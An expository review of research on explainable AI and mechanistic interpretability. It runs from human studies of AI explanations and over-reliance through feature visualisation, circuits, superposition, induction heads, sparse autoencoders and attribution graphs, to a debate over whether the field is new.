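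In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal (not Mohit Bansal, Hase's co-author), Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one of these studies, people correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone classified 87.0% correctly. In such a case, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, and leaving the decision to the AI would raise it further.

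Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. For the reviews, they paid a bonus that nobody could earn by always following the AI.

On beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence got 89%, better than either alone. When the display also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, they got 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations.

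On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. These effects can cancel out. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain when it is right adds 0.84 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of about 5 points when it is wrong cancels that gain.

For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that these people had learned to rely on the AI less. Turek reports that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, while other studies find the opposite. This difference may likewise depend on whether users know enough to recognise the mistake.

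The researchers also showed people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A user who doubts the AI's answer may still not know the right one.

### Explanations in fluent language

Language models can now write explanations that read like a colleague's reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared how people used AI advice with and without a written rationale. They followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases with the rationale and 69.9% without it. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with the rationale and 40.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain in following correct advice is real, but the paper warns against reading it as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

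*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Of 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share of participants who outperformed the AI was similar with neutral explanations and lower in the conditions labelled "extreme" and "low" persuasion. This exploratory analysis gives no reason to think that more persuasive explanations lead to better decisions.

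Letting users ask questions may not solve the problem either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a chat assistant that explains a model's advice. It reports that over-reliance increased, partly because users were more trusting and felt the explanations were more useful. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered made better decisions.

Trust itself is easier to raise. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that full explanations led to significantly higher trust scores than no explanations. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found a correlation between explainability and trust, but the results differed widely between studies.

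### What the studies show together

The 2026 meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* covers 4,589 participants. On average, people performed better with an AI that explained its outputs than with no AI. Most of this benefit came from the AI's advice, and the explanations added little. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. An earlier version by Haag (2025) also concluded that explanations were not the decisive reason for the improvement.

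Results from medicine look better, but some studies don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported better diagnoses, and four found no significant change. In one of these studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI whose output included heat maps, but the AI's answer alone might have produced much of that gain.

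### Easy tasks, lay users and weak explanations

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that many of the disappointing experiments were poor tests. Almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is positive, so an explanation adds little. Turek's finding about difficult tasks supports this objection. But explanations didn't help with the law school questions either, and those were hard enough that people answered only 67% correctly on their own.

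Many participants were also online workers with no special knowledge and little at stake. Experts might use explanations better, but the evidence is mixed. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes two projects with specialists, one on detecting fraud in online shopping and one on matching papers with peer reviewers. Standard explanation methods did not improve performance in either. Studies with experts are also often small. For example, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten sonographers used an explainable model to estimate the age of a fetus.

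The objection about weak explanations has more support. In one of Hase and Bansal's tests, a network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. After an edit replaced "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", among other changes, the network rated the sentence negative. LIME had given the words it listed such small weights that nobody could have predicted the switch from them.

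*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much the explanations could add to what people already knew. They could add very little when people judged the sentiment of texts, which is consistent with how little they helped. When people had to detect deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that provide the information they lack. AIhub reports that in the peer review project, a method designed for the task, which highlighted relevant text, helped more than standard explanations or no explanations.

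Better explanations may help only if users can also learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI had conditions that told participants whether their decisions were right. But Bansal and colleagues gave this feedback after every review, so a lack of feedback cannot explain their result.

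### Reducing over-reliance

Whether an explanation helps depends on the circumstances as well as the explanation itself. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring.

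Another approach is to withhold the AI's advice until people have decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. The researchers compared it with AI advice plus explanations in 16 conditions, using 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people, and found it more accurate in 11. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve dermatologists' accuracy, while the independent procedure raised it by 3 percentage points. The procedure did worse in some conditions with fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were barely better than chance and so added little.

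## How did work on image networks lead to mechanistic interpretability?

Many researchers who studied image networks wanted to know how the networks worked, whether or not the answer helped a user. In 2009 they could generate an image of what a single unit responds to. By 2020 some were working out small algorithms from the weights, and researchers soon applied this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, to language models.

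### Drawing what a unit responds to

The weights into a first-layer unit form a picture, because there is one weight for each pixel. Units in higher layers take their input from other units, so nobody can draw their weights this way. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, instead searched for the image that activates a unit most:

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

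Here h_ij is the activation of unit i in layer j, before the nonlinear function. The trained weights θ stay fixed, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. Without the limit ρ, the program could raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger. For a unit with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and ρ = 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the weights.

This method, called activation maximisation, starts from random pixels, changes them along the gradient to increase the activation, and rescales the image after every step. Simonyan and colleagues later used the same idea to make images representing whole classes of object.

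Erhan and colleagues searched for the images that most strongly activated individual units in networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They started the search from nine random images per unit and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units responded to shapes resembling digits, others to corners. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked before because the data were so simple.

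### Deconvolution and a better network

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus worked with ordinary photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they started from a real image that strongly activated a unit and traced the activation back to the pixels. They kept that one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and then repeated three steps for each layer on the way down:

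1. Undo the pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so the program records where it was and puts the value back there. If a region held 1, 5, 2 and 0, the 5 returns to its place and the rest become 0.
2. Replace negative values with zero.
3. Apply the layer's own filters in reverse, by flipping them vertically and horizontally.

The result is a picture of the parts of the photograph that activated the unit. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations for each feature map. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs for one map in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

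Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The pictures showed that its first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. They also showed artefacts in the second layer, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first-layer filters moving across the image in large steps of four pixels. They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the steps from four pixels to two. With five guesses per image, the error fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. They report the two changes only together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

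### Matching units with concepts

These pictures still needed a person to say what they showed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with a collection of images in which people had labelled nearly 1,200 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts ranged from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit k, the program marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5%. It then compares these marks M_k with the labels L_c for each concept c:

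IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

This "intersection over union" is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 200, and 60 are in both, the score is 60/240 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its score exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar, since an overlap of 12 pixels would pass in the same example.

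Human raters accepted 71% of the program's labels for interpretable units in the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the bottom layer, they accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of those written by people.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units, since an earlier study had found no difference. They replaced the 256 units of the top layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation, which loses no information. If one unit detects lamps and another grass, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units that each respond to both. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, although a network could use it to classify images exactly as well as before. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with single units, even though good performance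 did not require this.

A match between a unit and a concept is a correlation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that it doesn't show that removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

### Concepts as directions

A concept may also be spread over many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept by example and then measured its effect on a class:

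1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph of the class, compute S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. S is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise the score.
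4. Report the share of photographs for which S is positive.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), S is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.9. Training on random images also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores differed significantly from 0.5.

As expected, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine". The concept "female" was also highly relevant to "apron". In a network that graded eye disease in diabetics, a sign of moderate disease had a relatively high score for the mild grade. This score pointed to a real error, because the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

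In a controlled test, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written into them and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then measured how much each network depended on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. The concept scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty online workers who looked at saliency maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. No workers saw the concept scores, so the test doesn't show that people would have understood those better.

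The score counts only the sign of S. *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that even a large S does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision, because the gradient can saturate here too. The method also finds only concepts that someone has thought of testing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach, which looks for the parts of a network that match a given concept, with reverse engineering, which starts from the parts and tries to find out what they do.

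### Better pictures, and a unit for cats and cars

Much of the reverse engineering of image networks appeared in Distill, an online journal known for interactive figures. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert returned to activation maximisation. Used alone on large networks, this method produces noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing in a real photograph. One remedy is to penalise fine-grained patterns, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A third is to search only among images from a model of realistic pictures, but then it is unclear which details come from the network under study.

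A single picture can also mislead. One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. When the three researchers generated several pictures at once and optimized them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit fit this pattern, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The three researchers concluded that single units are not necessarily the right parts to study. They found that random directions also often looked meaningful, though less often than single units did, which fits the result of Bau and colleagues.

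These pictures showed what units detect but not how the network used them. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) cited this gap as its motivation and combined visualisation with attribution. For each position in a photograph, its method drew the combination of units active there and scored that combination's influence on the classification. For a Labrador, a user could see that the network had detected floppy ears and how this affected the classification, but not the steps in between.

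### Reading a car detector from its weights

The "Circuits" programme tried to recover those steps. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compares a network to a computer program with its variable names removed. Researchers have to work out what each unit means before they can read the weights between units as instructions.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues' *Zoom In* (2020) describes a car detector, a unit in the middle of Google's image network InceptionV1. Three of its important inputs come from units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid with one weight for each relative position. Windows excite the car unit at the top of the grid and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. Car bodies excite it, especially at the bottom.

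With invented round numbers and only two positions, the weights might be:

| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +1 | +2 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

Suppose the bias is −4 and each input is either 0 or 1. For windows above a body and wheels, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2, and the unit comes on. For an upside-down car, it is −1 + 1 − 1 − 4 = −5, and the unit stays off. Wheels alone give 2 − 4 = −2, so a bicycle does not activate it. A saliency map would show only that the parts matter, but the weights also show how they are arranged.

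In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) drew the combined input at each position of a car unit's grid and again found windows above wheels. They also caution that researchers usually look at the largest weights, though nobody knows how much the many small ones matter, and that multiplying weights across several layers can hide an influence. If a unit excites a boundary detector by one route and inhibits it by another, the two effects may cancel in the calculation, even though each is strong on certain images.

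### Three claims

Olah and colleagues organised the programme around three claims, which they called speculative:

| Claim | Main evidence in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Features are the basic parts of a network. They correspond to directions, often single units, and people can understand them. | Detailed studies of units such as curve detectors, and thousands of hours of looking at others |
| Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. | A few worked examples in InceptionV1, including curves, dog heads and cars |
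| Similar features and circuits form in different networks. | Curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image networks |

The evidence was strongest for curve detectors. Images optimised for these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. The units respond to artificial curves in their preferred orientation but not to straight lines. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph, one unit's response gradually faded as the response of the unit for the next angle grew. The weights into the units implement curve detection, and later units use the output to build circles and spirals. The team also set weights by hand to follow their account of the algorithm, and the artificial units behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later described this reconstruction in full.

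This is a higher standard of evidence than Karpathy's coloured text. But curves are among the simplest things an image network detects, so success with them is little evidence about the units near the output. A more complex circuit recognises dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and then join in units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They left that test of the dog circuit to a later article.

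They called their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, reports curve-detecting units in every vision model the team had explored in detail, but showing that different networks contain similar circuits would also require comparing their weights.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

The unit for cats and cars became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several unrelated things. Its optimised picture contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape that cats and cars share. Such units make circuits much harder to read, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships.

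The car circuit suggested why some units respond to unrelated things. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving cars a separate unit. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

Two units are enough to show how this works. They can store three features, A, B and C, if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

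A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the activations multiplied by its direction, or zero if that sum is negative. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A has a nonzero reading. The same works for B or C alone. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The code therefore works well only for features that are rarely active together. It also makes the units polysemantic, since the first unit has a nonzero activation for all three features.

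In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed that training can produce such codes. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, the networks stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

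### Induction heads

By then, many of these researchers had turned to transformer language models, which compute attention using many parallel components called heads. Researchers could study these heads without first solving the problem of polysemantic units.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described a circuit of two heads that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Anna Pavlovna" has appeared once, and the model has just read "Anna" again:

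1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information from each word to the one after it. The position of "Pavlovna" therefore records that the previous word was "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer looks for positions that record "Anna" as the previous word, and gives "Pavlovna" a high attention weight.
3. This later head, the induction head, copies what it finds there and makes "Pavlovna" more likely as the next word.

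The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output. It also works on random sequences, so it does not depend on the model having learned the name.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small models with only attention layers made them worse at this. For large models, the evidence that induction heads produce this ability was mostly correlational.

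Induction heads may explain why the LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained kept failing on "Mary", though none of these studies tested this interpretation. A name's spelling is useful only if the name returns, so an LSTM would have to store it just in case, while an induction head can look it up when needed. But GRUs, which are also recurrent networks, learned to repeat random symbols when Csordás and colleagues trained them only on that task. The LSTM also predicted characters, while the models with induction heads predicted whole words or parts of words, so their results are not directly comparable.

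### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads mostly move information between positions. To find out what information they move, researchers had to deal with superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo it. It takes a list of activations x from the language model and rewrites it in terms of a much longer list of features f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. In a common version, training minimises

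loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

In the two-unit example, feature B gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three true directions needs only B, with an activation of 1, so its penalty is λ. One that uses the horizontal and vertical axes needs two features, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the true directions. It also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the activations of the features it finds. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when B's activation is 0.95 instead of 1.

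In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to 512 units of a one-layer transformer and extracted thousands of features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published similar work that autumn. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When the researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

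This intervention shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that the list of features is complete. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features is like the window and wheel detectors without the weights that join them. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to show how features in a language model lead to one another. (The graphs of influence between words in a prompt, described earlier, have the same name but do not use internal features.) Their method has five steps:

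1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Its features read the input to one layer and predict the outputs of that layer and later ones.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Hold its attention weights fixed, and add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong, so that the output matches exactly.
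3. Compute the direct effect of each feature on each later one, which is its activation times the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
4. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings.
5. Change features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the effect.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a route from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", along with a more direct route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned it.

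### How much do these accounts cover?

Some of these researchers estimated what their work had captured. The table also includes two results from other groups. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chooses the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

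| Account | What it captured |
|---|---|
| Circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small (2022) | 87% of the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names, on average |
| Autoencoders for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | at least 65% of the variance in the activations |
| Autoencoder for GPT-4 (2024) | with reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation |
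| Cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model (2025) | the same most likely next word as the model in about 50% of cases, without corrections |
| Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The highest is for a single type of sentence in a small model. A reconstruction that explains 65% of the variance can still miss the part that determines an answer. The figure for attribution graphs depends on the researchers' judgement, and even a successful graph covers only one prompt and does not explain the attention weights.

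Sparse autoencoders have also fallen short in practical tests. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Two months earlier, Sharkey and colleagues had warned that the methods for dividing a network into parts lacked solid theoretical foundations.

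By late 2026, researchers had developed many variants, but no single method had replaced the others. Barez and colleagues list recurring faults of sparse autoencoders: some features never activate, several may duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. Their survey also covers models trained with few nonzero weights to make circuits easier to read from the start, and AI agents that automate parts of the analysis.

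Researchers have also reopened the question of which parts of a network to study. Cammarata, who helped to start the Circuits programme, says that most single units are understandable after all. If that is right, some of the effort to find other features to study in their place was unnecessary.

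## Is mechanistic interpretability new, or earlier work under another name?

Whether mechanistic interpretability is new depends partly on what the term means, and researchers use it in several ways. By 1986 researchers could read a small algorithm from a network's weights, and by 2019 they had switched off single units in a language model to find out which ones it depended on. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language models later, in 2021 or 2022.

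### A name meant to exclude saliency maps

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah's account of why. In about 2018, Olah was working at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Most work on interpreting image networks used saliency maps, which many of Olah's colleagues distrusted. On a walk shortly before Olah left, a senior colleague said that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to look again, because working out how weights implement an algorithm is a different project from highlighting pixels.

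The term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared publicly in the Circuits articles, which began in March 2020. Nelson Elhage and colleagues first defined it explicitly in 2021, after several members of the Circuits team had moved to Anthropic. They described it as an attempt to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

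Other researchers soon used the name more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that formed around the Circuits work
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI

The same work can count as mechanistic interpretability under one meaning of the term but not another. The table applies the four meanings to examples from this history.

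| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (2022) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number units of Lakretz and colleagues (2019) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Karpathy's quote cell (2015) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder features, without interventions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| LIME (2016) | no | no | no | yes |

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head explanation would not qualify, because it covers only how a model that has read "ABABA" finds what followed "A" earlier. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the "B" into a prediction.

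### Two communities and one kind of model

Around 2020, "machine learning" often meant computer vision. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In vision, studying circuits instead of saliency maps was a real change of direction.

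Researchers in language processing, by contrast, had been probing hidden states, studying attention and testing single units, sometimes by intervention, since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in November 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL conferences. In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

In December 2021 the Circuits researchers, now at Anthropic, turned to language models too. Many people who joined them came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether. They often worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared the findings would speed up the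 development of dangerous capabilities. As a result, many language researchers did not know the new community existed.

When newcomers working on mechanistic interpretability began submitting papers to academic conferences, language researchers complained on social media that these papers reinvented old methods. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov wrote that a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of work on the same topics. In 2024 Andreas wrote that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability "seems to be mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

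Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the language community, and they suggest that many of its members later adopted the new label because it attracted students and grants. In slides for a talk on the paper, they add that members of the newer community rarely attended the language researchers' conferences, despite invitations. These complaints are good evidence of a social divide but weaker evidence about the methods, which have to be compared directly.

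### The case for a break

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a type of user and situation. LIME may help someone choose between two classifiers, and a counterfactual explanation may help someone who was refused a loan. But these results together do not explain how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them, and rebuilding the mechanism to check the explanation.

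Their example of the practical difference is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label naming another object on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as that object. A heat map would highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found units that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. Once they knew this, they could easily explain the mistake and predict others like it.

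Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve circuit in InceptionV1. It has more than 50,000 parameters, yet the Circuits team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. But the circuit is a small part of one network, and the field has not yet achieved its aim of explaining a whole system.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

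- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, and not a product that adds prompts, tools or other models to it.
- **Ontic.** It refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process step by step, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" only states a law. "The atoms vibrate more and move further apart" describes a mechanism.
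- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

They also require a faithful explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its final output. For example, the arithmetic networks of Hupkes and colleagues could work through the brackets recursively or keep a running total. Both methods give the same answer but pass through different intermediate values, so someone who attributed the wrong method to a network could predict every answer and still be wrong about how the network reached it.

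Ayonrinde and Jaburi call mechanistic interpretability a third variety of explanation, alongside models designed to be interpretable and post hoc explanations, because it looks for an explanation already present in the trained network, while a post hoc method may only produce a story that fits the outputs. This definition separates the field from post hoc methods such as LIME, but not from earlier work. Rumelhart and colleagues' 1986 account of the symmetry detector already counts as mechanistic interpretability because it meets the definition's four conditions: it concerned the network itself, referred to its actual weights, followed every step, and could have failed on any of the 64 inputs.

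Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. He calls Olah one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for opening the black box and understanding all its pieces. Amodei admits that his work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic has coloured this view. Still, the studies of the 1980s and 1990s were mostly separate projects on small networks, and nobody then tried to catalogue the units of a large one.

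### Automata and circuits

Barez and colleagues include Hinton, Elman, the researchers who extracted automata from neural networks, and Karpathy in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although all of them worked before the name existed. They also compare recent searches for circuits in language models with the extraction of automata in the 1990s. In both cases, researchers start from a trained network and produce a much smaller description of the procedure it follows.

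An automaton describes a network using abstract states and arrows between them, and no particular weight corresponds to an arrow, whereas a circuit consists of the network's own attention heads, units or features. Researchers can disable one of these components and check whether the network's behaviour changes as their account predicts, which Omlin and Giles could not do with the states of an automaton.

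In the older method, the automaton gives an answer for every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues could search for strings on which it disagreed with the network. Circuit research mostly lacks this advantage, because a circuit usually covers one type of sentence and an attribution graph covers one prompt.

Kolen's warning that extraction could produce an automaton that the network did not contain also applies to attribution graphs. These graphs depend on a substitute network that imitates part of the original, and Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give the same output through different algorithms. The substitute may therefore contain features and circuits that the original lacks. Researchers can reduce this risk by intervening on the original model, but only for the parts and prompts they test.

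### Readable units, probes and directions

Karpathy and colleagues found the quote cell by looking at text coloured according to the cell's value. Researchers interpret sparse autoencoder features in much the same way, from the texts that activate them most, although a language model now often writes the description. Setting a value by hand is also an older technique. Radford and colleagues fixed their sentiment unit at +1 or −1 in 2017, seven years before Anthropic's researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

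Sparse autoencoders added a way to find millions of features that no single unit represents, without a person choosing each one by eye.

Linear directions have a similarly long history. In 2013, the word2vec system represented each word as a list of numbers, and simple arithmetic on these lists could capture meaning. Taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a result close to "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see traces of this in the steering vectors of the 2020s. To steer a model, researchers add a chosen direction v to its activations while it writes:

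new h = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the change. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they moved a network's state to reduce a probe's error. For a linear probe, the gradient of the usual error points along the probe's weights, so their method also shifts the state along a single direction. But they needed to know the correct answer for each sentence. Researchers can choose a steering vector once and apply it to any prompt, so they can use it to control a model as well as to test a probe.

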